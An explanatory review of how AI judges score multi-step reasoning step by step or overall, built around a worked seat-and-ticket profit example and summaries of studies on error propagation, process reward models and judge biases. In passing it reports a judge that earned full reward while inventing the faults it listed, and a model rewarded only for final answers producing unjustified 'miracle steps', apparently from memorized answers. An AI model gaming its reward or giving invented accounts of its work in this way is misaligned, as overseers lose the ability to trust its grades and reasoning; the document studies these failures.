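# Step-wise and overall scoring of multi-step reasoning, and whether automated judges follow how steps depend on each other

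## Steps, scores and what it means for one step to depend on another

Step-wise and overall scoring are two ways of grading a multi-step solution, which is written reasoning that reaches its answer through a series of smaller results, typically a worked answer to a mathematics problem. Language models now write many of these solutions, because writing out intermediate steps helps them with hard problems, and they also do much of the grading. A model that grades a solution, whether prompted or specially trained, is called a judge. An overall score is the judge's grade or verdict for the whole solution, and a step-level score is its grade or verdict for a single step.

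Either kind of score can fail to reflect how steps build on each other. An early mistake can make nearly every later figure wrong even if the writer does everything else correctly, or it can affect only one line. A judge that can't tell these cases apart may blame the wrong line or penalize the writer several times for one mistake. Most of the evidence on whether judges follow these dependencies comes from mathematics, with some from physics exams, question answering and tasks that a model carries out through software.

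*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the ways of building a judge. A common one is a language model with a small scoring layer on top, which outputs only a number. It is fast, but it gives no reason for a low score, and training it often takes expensive human labels on individual steps. The main alternative is an ordinary language model that writes a critique before its verdict, which takes more computing time. Two common terms in this literature are "process reward model", a model trained to score each step of a solution, and "outcome reward model", a model trained to score a whole solution by whether its answer is right. "Reward" comes from reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model makes many attempts and a score steers it towards the better ones.

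### Where the grades go

One use of scores is to choose among several attempts at the same problem. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions, a judge scores each one, and the user keeps the highest scorer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that this raised the success rate on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, by 18.5 percentage points over the base model. The same judge also scored individual steps on TauBench, a benchmark for agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions). The agent proposed several candidate actions at each step and the judge scored them, which raised the success rate from 48.7% with one candidate to 55.7% with nine.

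Judges are also used in training, where their scoring tendencies matter more because the model learns whatever earns a high score. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to read a proof, list its faults and give it 0, 0.5 or 1, then used that overall score as the reward for a proof-writing model. They didn't rely on checking final answers because a model can get a right answer through bad logic or lucky errors, and many proofs have no final number to check. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a similar method for a much smaller prover, with a rubric-based grade as the reward and a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the judge to keep training quick. The judge in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives more detailed results. It decides whether the solution meets each rubric item and, if so, gives the number of the step that meets it. A separate prompt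 is used to judge each step's logic.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, also rely on judges, and some combine step scores with an overall score. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level engineering problems, the model being tested writes its solution in eight fixed stages. A judge scores each stage, and software then carries the effect of failures through a graph of how the stages depend on each other to produce a single mark out of 10. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) uses a panel of models to find process errors in solutions to school exam questions. The panel's agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a single GPT-5 judge and 0.92 between the two experts.

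Marking real students' work looks harder. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 224 answers from high-school exams and a step-wise marking rubric. The best judge was off by two marks or more on 26.3% of the answers, whereas two human markers who both graded a sample of 50 never differed by that much. All four judges did better on language models' solutions to the same problems, which is a reason for caution about judges whose results come from machine-written text. The judges were models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. In England, the exam regulator Ofqual (2026) states that using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark does not comply with its regulations.

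### The hall example

This section uses a small problem to define its terms. A hall has 12 rows of 15 seats. The organisers hold back 40 seats and sell the rest at $8 each. Hiring the hall costs $50 an hour for 6 hours, plus a flat $200. How much profit do they make? A correct solution and two faulty ones follow.

| Step | Correct solution | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seats in the hall | 12 × 15 = 180 | 12 × 15 = 170 | 12 × 15 = 170 |
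| 2. Seats for sale | 180 − 40 = 140 | 170 − 40 = 130 | 170 − 30 = 140 |
| 3. Ticket income | 140 × $8 = $1,120 | 130 × $8 = $1,040 | 140 × $8 = $1,120 |
| 4. Cost of hire | 6 × $50 + $200 = $500 | 6 × $50 + $200 = $500 | 6 × $50 + $200 = $500 |
| 5. Profit | $1,120 − $500 = $620 | $1,040 − $500 = $540 | $1,120 − $500 = $620 |

A step's premises are the earlier steps and given facts it uses. Step 2 uses step 1 and the fact that the organisers hold back 40 seats. Step 4 uses only the hire charges in the question and no earlier step. Step 5 uses steps 3 and 4.

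Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give a formal version, in which premises are earlier steps only. Write F(s | P) = 1 if a reader can check step s from the set of steps P alone, and 0 if not. P is then the premise set of s under two conditions:

- F(s | P) = 1, so the set is sufficient.
- F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P, so the set contains nothing spare.

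For step 5 the set is {3, 4}. Without step 4, nothing accounts for the $500. Adding step 1 would break the second condition, because a reader who has the ticket income doesn't need the seat count to check the profit.

A dependency graph is a diagram with the steps as points and an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. The hall solution has four arrows: 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 4 to 5. They never form a loop, since a step can only use what comes before it. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) test whether models can draw such graphs for questions that take several lookups to answer. They require arrows to stand for immediate dependencies, so an arrow from 1 to 5 would be wrong, because the seat count affects the profit only through steps 2 and 3. They also say that a misplaced arrow does the most harm where separate lines of reasoning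 meet, as at step 5.

Real solutions are much longer than five lines, but each point still has few arrows into it. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) drew graphs for 1,260 solutions by five models, mostly with the help of other models. One of the five, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 points per graph on AIME problems, yet the average number of arrows into a point was between 1.3 and 2.0 for every combination of model and task. The graphs also include things that the hall solution lacks, such as plans, doubts and abandoned attempts, and use 14 kinds of arrow to cover them. The four arrows in the hall solution are all of one kind, from a premise to a result.

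### The written argument and the computation behind it

All of this concerns the written argument. Liu and Wu's team treat the graph as "an output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning process". A written solution may not show the computation that produced it, since a model could in principle arrive at $620 before writing anything and then fill in the steps.

Two experiments suggest that the gap is real. Lee and colleagues hid an earlier step from the model's attention and measured how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed. For QwQ-32B on AIME problems, this measure did not predict which steps depend on which in the written argument significantly better than linking each step to its nearest predecessors. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each point in its own solution to see how often it reached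 the same final answer. One solution contained two very similar remarks that there might be an error somewhere. One left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. In tests mostly on small models, judges that read only the text identified such influential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the estimated ceiling.

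The written dependencies are still worth checking, because a marker can check whether $540 follows from $1,040 and $500 without knowing how the writer or model came up with it.

### Where an error starts and how far it travels

In version A the writer makes one multiplication mistake, in step 1, and uses the result correctly from then on. Step 1 contains a native error, a mistake made in the step itself. Steps 2, 3 and 5 contain inherited errors: each follows correctly from its premises, but its result is wrong because a premise is wrong. Step 4 is unaffected because no chain of arrows leads to it from step 1.

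Two tests of whether a step is correct give different results for this solution. A step is locally valid if it follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true, and four of the five steps pass this test. A step has prefix correctness if neither it nor any earlier step contains an error, and none of the five passes. Step 4 fails even though it is true, properly worked out and independent of the mistake, because prefix correctness is based on the order of the steps and ignores the dependencies between them.

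Version B has two native errors. The writer again gets 170 seats from 12 × 15, then subtracts 30 where the question gives 40. The mistakes cancel, so step 2 arrives at the true figure of 140 and the final answer is right. A judge that looked only at the line 170 − 30 = 140 would find no error, because the arithmetic is correct. The line is wrong only when checked against its premises, which give 170 − 40. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) would class it as ungrounded, meaning that it gets the given facts wrong, and would class 12 × 15 = 170 as an invalid derivation.

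Step 3 of version B is harder to classify. It depends on a faulty step, but its result, $1,120, is correct, so it contains no inherited error in the sense above. Mukherjee and colleagues call a valid step with at least one incorrect premise an "accumulation error", and their procedure treats a premise as incorrect if the earlier step is labeled an error. Since step 2 has that label, their rule would flag steps 3 and 5 of version B, although both figures are right. In version A the two definitions agree on every step.

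The first error is the earliest step that contains a native error, which is step 1 in both versions. It may not be the first step that a judge rejects. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a faulty step can look plausible until its consequences appear in later steps. For example, a judge might accept 12 × 15 = 170 and reject only the $540. That judge would have detected an error but failed at localization, or naming the step that contains it.

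An accurate overall score doesn't guarantee that a judge has correctly located the errors either. Shao and colleagues noticed that a judge trained only to match experts' scores could receive full reward while inventing the faults it listed. They added a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. With that check included in the reward, the average quality of the judge's analyses, as the second model rated it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

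Judges can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing a wrong step or solution, such as step 1 of either version. A false alarm is rejecting a correct one, such as step 4. Papers differ on which of these they call a "false positive", depending on whether they treat the judge as looking for correct work or for mistakes.

### Three questions about one step

Asking a judge to check a step can mean asking whether it is true, whether it follows from its premises, or how its failure would affect later steps. A step can be false and still follow from its premises, like "130 seats for sale" in version A, or be true without following from them, like "140 seats for sale" in version B.

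You et al. make the same distinction between a claim that does not follow and a claim that is false. For example, a story in which Sarah puts on running shoes neither implies nor contradicts the claim that she lives in Philadelphia. Published work is less consistent about what makes a step valid. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some evaluators count a step as valid if earlier steps entail it, others if earlier steps don't contradict it, and others, mostly in mathematics and logic, if it is "correct". Step 2 of version A is valid under the first two definitions. Under the third, its validity depends on labelling conventions, which vary between benchmarks.

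Much of the field also scores steps by what Lee and Hockenmaier call utility, or whether the step helps to reach the right answer. Utility can be estimated automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. This method needs only the correct answer and no human labels, but it does not measure validity. Anyone who continues sensibly from step 2 of version B will end at $620, so the incorrect subtraction would earn a high score. Lee and Hockenmaier trace most of the mismatch between utility and validity to steps like this, which are logically wrong but still lead to the correct answer.

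How many later steps an error can spoil depends on the graph. A wrong figure in step 1 can spoil three later steps, while one in step 4 can spoil only step 5. Lee and colleagues studied long solutions from models trained to reason at length and found that 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, as in version B, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. These shares are approximate because a model judge decided which steps were wrong and another model drew most of the arrows, but the imbalance is large enough that a fair amount of mislabelling would not reverse it.

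Judges have both overestimated and underestimated how far an error spreads. *VISCO* (2024), a study of models that reason about images, found that judges expected errors to spread much further than they did. When the researchers planted an error in the middle of an otherwise correct solution, the judges also faulted unrelated sentences, which in the hall example would mean rejecting step 4 because of step 1. You et al. describe the opposite failure, in which a judge that reads the whole solution at once accepts a late step because it agrees with an earlier wrong one, as such a judge would accept the $540.

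## How an overall score can hide an error

The simplest overall score comes from software that checks only whether the final answer matches the known one. Version B of the hall problem gets the same score as the correct solution, because its two mistakes cancel out and both solutions end at $620. A judge that reads the whole solution has more information, but a single grade doesn't show where the faults are or how much each one lowered the grade. The judge may also have relied more on the answer or the writing style than on the steps.

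### Right answers by the wrong route

Cancelling errors are only one way to reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Four annotators then examined its solutions to competition problems where the final answer was right, and found six kinds of flaw in the reasoning.

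| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0, but the true solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | After confused working, writes x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
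| Unproven assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which the largest one turns out to be | 18 |
| Harmless error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flaw. The most likely explanation is that the model partly memorized the answers during training, although the experiment shows only a correlation.

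### How often it happens

In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in solutions by 12 open models. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% had a flawed step on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 18.8% on MATH, which contains competition problems. On two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. Those models are long out of date, but later work has also found that the share rises with difficulty.

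For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduates check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length. Of 117 right answers, only 49.6% had sound reasoning, and none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that models with similar final-answer scores can differ widely in how often their proofs are valid. OpenAI's o3 scored about as well on final answers as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but only 59.5% of its right answers came with a valid proof, a notably lower share than for the other two.

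The rate was much lower in a study of stronger models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. Part of the difference from Guo and colleagues' figure is probably because the studies defined errors differently. Guo's annotators rejected solutions with logical gaps, whereas Yeadon's accepted an omitted proof as long as nothing the model wrote was false. The labels are also uncertain, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

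Software can remove that uncertainty for simple enough problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school-style problems with steps that a program can check. Among right answers, 0.5% had invalid reasoning on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. Training for twice as long made no difference.

These flaws don't always matter, since a slip in an abandoned attempt does no harm. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models list the defects in one model's solutions to AIME 2026 problems. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects in solutions with the right answer, of which it called 0.17 fatal, and 4.86 in solutions with a wrong answer, of which it called 2.31 fatal. Figures like these depend on the models doing the labelling. When Lee and colleagues used a different model to draw their graphs of DeepSeek-R1's AIME solutions,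 the share of errors that fed into a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%.

Stronger models seem to reach right answers through flawed reasoning less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, while o4-mini's was flawed in 12 of 25. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best models, although an earlier study it cites found that the gap grows with model size.

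### Sound steps around a bad one

If a 20-step proof has one wrong step and all the others depend on it, a judge that averages the step scores would still give the proof 95%, even though it doesn't establish its conclusion. Judges that score the solution as a whole don't necessarily average, but a long run of good work can still make a flawed solution look sound.

Checking only the final answer may miss errors in solutions whose steps are all relevant and coherent. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 solutions to grade-school problems, half of them with at least one invalid step, and called the set MRa-GSM8K. Experts in mathematics education marked each step for relevance (does it address a necessary part of the question?) and coherence (does it follow logically from the steps before?). Flawed solutions reached the right answer 52% of the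 time when every step was both relevant and coherent, and 24% of the time otherwise. With only about 50 flawed solutions, these percentages could easily shift, but the direction makes sense. A solution that stays on the problem and contains one slip is more likely to reach the right answer than one that wanders off, and a check of the answer alone then misses the slip.

Averaging over problems loses information too. Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-ρ*, turned 606 science and mathematics problems into templates and made ten variants of each by changing the numbers, shapes or colours. A judge, GPT-5.4, compared the steps of each solution with a reference solution. It worked out precision P, the share of the solution's steps that are valid, and recall R, the share of the reference steps that the solution covers. Step F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R). Azmi and colleagues report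 it in two ways:

- Average step F1 is the mean over all the variants.
- Worst-case step F1 takes the lowest of the ten scores for each template, then averages those over the templates.

A model that scores 100 on nine variants and 40 on the tenth has an average of 94 and a worst case of 40. These are the results for GPT-5.4's own solutions, judged first by GPT-5.4 and then by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Subject | Average (GPT-5.4 judging) | Worst case | Average (Gemini judging) | Worst case |
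|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.0 | 67.8 | 86.5 | 66.5 |
| Physics | 92.2 | 79.2 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| Chemistry | 93.4 | 79.0 | 93.2 | 77.7 |
| Biology | 81.1 | 60.3 | 80.0 | 55.0 |
| Computer science | 89.4 | 75.1 | 84.8 | 66.0 |

The gap between the average and worst-case scores ranges from 13.0 to 20.8 points when GPT-5.4 is the judge and from 15.5 to 25.0 when Gemini is, so GPT-5.4 favouring its own work doesn't explain it. Some of the gap is unavoidable because the lowest of ten varying scores is always below their mean, and random variation in the solutions or the judging adds to it.

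Inherited errors probably account for some of the rest. The judge is instructed to treat a step with a wrong value as invalid, so a model that misreads a length in the picture can lose credit for every later step that uses it. Azmi and colleagues inspected 52 templates that GPT-5.4 got wrong and found that 63.5% of the failures were misreadings of the picture. A low worst-case score could therefore result from many bad steps or one misreading, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

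### Missing steps and fluent writing

A missing step gives a judge no written statement to mark wrong. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found such logical gaps in 85% of solutions on average across models, and miscalculations in only 6.8%.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested three fairly small judges, which passed between 78% and 95% of solutions with a required step deleted. The judges had to decide whether the answer follows, so passing a solution is defensible if a reader can work out the missing step. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact, but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step.

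An overall score may partly reflect writing style. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) could predict 70% to 75% of judges' verdicts on mathematics solutions from simple features such as the parts of speech in the text. The judges also tended to favour solutions by stronger models even when the answer was wrong. Stronger models write better solutions on average, so this preference is a reasonable guess about quality, but it does not help a judge identify a strong model's bad solutions.

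### Reading the steps in the light of the answer

A judge that knows or believes the answer is right may grade the earlier steps more leniently. One name for this bias is "fallacy oversight", and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests for it along with other biases.

Yeadon and colleagues had eight judges read the physics solutions with and without the correct answer. When they supplied the answer, they also warned in the prompt that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. With the answer, the judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of clean ones they passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in catching errors came from solutions that reached a wrong answer, where the judges caught 30 percentage points more. On the 24 flawed solutions that reached a right answer, they caught 8 points fewer,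 a change small enough to be chance.

The researchers then kept the solutions unchanged but gave the judges false answers. Seven judges saw 82 flawed solutions, each with its own wrong answer presented as the known correct one. Their flagging rate was 66 points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. When 50 clean solutions were paired with a false answer that contradicted them, the false alarm rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the solution, so naming a particular step doesn't prove that a judge has found something wrong with it.

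*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) looked for the same effect inside a judge, GPT-oss-20B. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell valid from invalid reasoning from the model's internal activity. It reached about 89% accuracy on solutions that the model had judged correctly, but fell below 50% on flawed solutions with right answers. They conclude that a right answer overrides the model's representation of the flaw. That may be so, but the model's verdict was always correct in the training cases, so the classifier may have learned to detect the verdict rather than the validity of the reasoning.

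A similar difficulty arises with students' work. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) compared how well models spot misconceptions in students' explanations. Two small, specially trained models caught at least 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers, but under 58% of those behind right answers. Gemini 3 Flash caught 83.6% of the misconceptions behind right answers while accepting 94.0% of the sound explanations. Two Llama models caught about as many but accepted only 55% to 68% of the sound explanations, so they would wrongly flag many students who had understood the work.

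### A proposed score for silent failures

Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a single number designed to expose these cases. They call a right answer with an invalid derivation a "silent failure", and distinguish it from the opposite case, in which a model reasons correctly and then copies down the wrong answer. Their score needs no answer key. It combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

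- Step validity, V, is high if a judge finds every step likely to follow from the problem and earlier steps. The weakest step gets extra weight.
- Support, S, is high if the steps imply the answer, and if editing a key step changes the answer in the direction predicted beforehand.
- Consensus, C, is high if the model gives the same answer when it solves the problem again, by default 16 times.
- Stability, D, is high if the new solutions that reach the most common answer also reason in similar ways.

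The score is 100 × V^a × S^b × C^c × D^d, where the weights a, b, c and d add up to 1. Multiplying the values makes it harder for three good ones to offset a bad one. If the weights are equal, validity is 0.1 and the other three values are 0.9, the score is 52, whereas an ordinary average would give 70.

No one has yet tested whether an overall score can hide an error. Shukla and colleagues propose a study with 2,400 expert-labelled solutions, but report no results, not even from a pilot. Their one example is a made-up solution that calculates the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. It miscalculates 55 − 40 as 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct answer of $15.

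The score may not work well on hard problems. If a model solves a problem only once in 16 attempts, that solution gets a low consensus value even though it is sound. If the model makes the same mistake every time, consensus and stability are both high. The method would also use an estimated 12 to 25 times as much text as writing the solution, and it gives no score if fewer than two of the edits pass its checks.

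### Faults that appear only in the whole

Some faults aren't in any step. A writer could work through the first three lines of the hall problem correctly and give $1,120 as the profit. Every calculation would be right, but the solution wouldn't answer the question. Similarly, an argument meant to cover all whole numbers might deal correctly with the even ones and then stop. A step-level judge can catch the gap if the writer states the general conclusion as a step and the judge checks it against its premises. If the writer never states that conclusion, only someone who compares the whole argument with the question will notice the missing case.

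A solution can also follow a poor strategy without containing a false step. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that use a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits, instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. Their automatic judge found shortcuts behind 8.2% to 44.1% of the right answers, depending on the model. Excluding these answers can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the problems right and Kimi-K3 got 46.9%, but the figures fell to 38.0% and 41.7% when answers reached by shortcuts were not counted.

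Not every shortcut is bad reasoning, though. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, tested the numbers nearby and found six primes with that product. Ren and colleagues count this as invalid because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the multiplication proves the answer. Their rates are therefore a better guide to whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended than to how often the reasoning is wrong. The automatic judge also missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified.

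An overall judge can look for faults like these if someone specifies what a complete solution needs. Mang and colleagues gave a judge a rubric for each problem, and it was better at detecting right answers reached by flawed reasoning than the step-level model they compared it with, although the rubric gave it extra information. When they used the judge's scores as a training reward, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attributed to the model writing out more of its working.

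Do and colleagues argue that the judge should read each step with only the question and the earlier steps in view, because later text can make a weak early step look justified. This prevents the answer from influencing how the judge scores the steps before it, but it also means the judge can't tell whether a later step covers a missing case.

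## How step-level scoring is set up

A judge's designers must decide whether it should see the later steps, where one step ends and the next begins, what a step's label means, and where the labels come from. Each choice affects which dependencies the judge can follow.

### Cutting a solution into steps

According to *Reasoning Jury*, most researchers split solutions into steps at blank lines. This takes little effort and leaves the text unchanged, but models differ in how often they leave blank lines. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had so many blank lines that the pieces were logically incomplete, while others had so few that one long paragraph combined several parts of the argument.

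A piece that is too large can mix right and wrong work. If steps 3 and 4 of version A shared a paragraph, that piece would contain an income figure that is wrong because of the seat count and a hire cost that doesn't depend on seats. No single label would fit both, and a graph of the solution couldn't show that the hire cost is independent. A piece that is too small may not make a claim. Cutting step 4 after "6 × $50" leaves "+ $200 = $500", which a judge can't check without the fragment before it.

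*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off: frequent cuts add noise and break up the context, while sparse ones dilute the feedback. An experiment in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives some idea of its size. The researchers divided a model's solutions into steps with a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), then trained the model to write shorter solutions by penalizing the steps that contributed least. Steps of 350 tokens worked best. Compared with these, 150-token steps lowered accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems from 86.5% to 83.6%, and 650-token steps lowered accuracy on AIME problems from 33.9% to 29.0% and made solutions over 50% longer. The experiment scored steps by how useful they were, so the best size for finding errors could be different.

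Checking proofs in smaller pieces seems to help with finding errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) divides a proof into chunks of at most k lines and has a model examine one chunk at a time. Smaller chunks improved detection but required more computation, and much of the extra work went into errors that a quicker reading would have found. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which classifies the kinds of thinking in models' solutions, divides them by paragraph to limit the labeling work. Dividing 100 of the solutions by sentence instead raised the share of pieces with only one kind of thinking from 73.2% to 89.0%, but produced 1.63 times as many pieces to label.

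A model can also redraw the boundaries between steps. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks from each solution and asked a model to insert new ones. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they discarded any whose final answer had changed. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, used the same method with a newer model and found changes in under 1%. Even rare changes could matter, because a model that corrects a mistake while adding line breaks removes the error that the judge is meant to find. *Reasoning Jury* avoids using a model to divide long solutions, partly because it may divide the same text differently each time.

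Some researchers instead control the form of the solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. For *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of Olympiad-level solutions, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the main ways of dividing reasoning into steps and concludes that the field has no agreed definition of a step.

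Splitting a proof by its logical content makes the dependencies between steps easier to see. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a model split a proof into the smallest claims that need their own justification and put intermediate claims before their consequences. Every mathematical sentence in the original must appear word for word in at least one step. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) go further and have a model rewrite the proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The rewrite can introduce or repair errors, so a model compares each block with the original. On competition problems, solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and 9.9 blocks, so the blocks were about the same size as the steps and differed mainly in what they stated explicitly.

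### What the judge sees

A process reward model normally receives the problem and every step up to and including the one it is scoring. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a special marker follows each step and the model outputs a score at each marker. Because the model processes text from left to right, nothing after a marker can affect the score there.

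This view includes all of a step's premises but doesn't identify them, so at step 4 of version A, the judge has to work out that the wrong seat count doesn't affect the cost of hire. The view also leaves out later steps, so the judge can't consider how the solution will use a step. If the writer later notices the mistake in step 1 and starts again, the correction doesn't affect the score for step 1.

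A prompted judge often reads the whole solution and returns a list of verdicts. It can follow dependencies between steps in either direction, but it also sees the final answer, which may bias its verdicts. Its instructions may not make clear how to treat dependencies. The standard prompt in *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, tells the judge to evaluate each step in a list independently. It gives no instructions for scoring a treatment decision that follows correctly from a misread test result. A second version of the prompt adds notes on each step's prerequisites, but the researchers used it only for diagnostic analysis, not for their main results.

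In the narrowest view, the judge sees only the problem and a single step. It can still reject 12 × 15 = 170, because that line uses only facts given in the problem. At 170 − 40 = 130, it can check the subtraction but can't see where the 170 came from. It might recalculate the number of seats from the problem and reject the line, or accept the line because the arithmetic is right. Either way, it can't tell that the error came from an earlier step.

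Barkallah and colleagues compared several of these views on the Hard2Verify solutions, using GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. When the judge saw one step alone, it caught a smaller share of the wrong steps, and a smaller share of its objections were right, than when it was asked about one step with the whole solution in view. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-step view, because the benchmark counts inherited errors as wrong and a judge that sees only one step can't trace them. Asking about each step separately didn't help much even with the full solution in view. The judge became more cautious, and it needed about 56 calls per solution to catch as many wrong steps as a single call that asked about all the steps together.

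Between these extremes, a judge can see a step with only its premises, which hides unrelated text and mistakes. Few systems do this. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey lists more than 40 evaluators and notes a partial context for only two.

A judge may also have a reference solution. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026), the judge first matches each step to the relevant reference steps, sentences of the problem and other steps of the same solution, then explains its verdict. The matches don't have to be one to one, so a solution can merge two reference steps or split one without losing credit.

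A reference shows whether a step's result is true, but not whether it follows from earlier steps. A judge that only compared results would pass step 2 of version B, despite its wrong subtraction, and reject the valid step 2 of version A. SPARE's links between steps of the same solution could help the judge notice both cases. But a linked step isn't necessarily a premise, because the instructions also count steps as related if they share wording or similar numbers.

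### What a label means

Even judges that see the same text may be answering different questions. Some labels record local validity (does the step follow from its premises?) and others prefix correctness (is everything so far free of error?). Many process reward models learn to estimate a third quantity, the chance that a continuation from this point reaches the right answer:

q_t = Pr(final answer correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

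This depends on both the solution so far and the model that continues it. A strong model that continues from step 1 of version A might recalculate 12 × 15, get 180 and finish at $620. Each time, the wrong step counts as one that leads to the right answer. A weaker model might keep the 170 and finish at $540 every time, so the same step would score zero. A correct step in a hard problem can also score close to zero if the model usually makes a mistake later.

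Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a model trained on q_t is a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. Both kinds of model can be useful. A value model can help someone choose which unfinished solution to continue, because one with a fixable mistake may be a better choice than one that is correct but stuck. Its score is misleading only if the user takes it as a judgment of whether the step is correct.

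The two ways of judging the step itself disagree about most of version A. The table also includes two other conventions.

| Step of version A | Local validity | Prefix correctness | Hard2Verify rule | Labels that stop at the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 15 = 170 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2. 170 − 40 = 130 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | No label |
| 3. 130 × $8 = $1,040 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | No label |
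| 4. 6 × $50 + $200 = $500 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | No label |
| 5. $1,040 − $500 = $540 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | No label |

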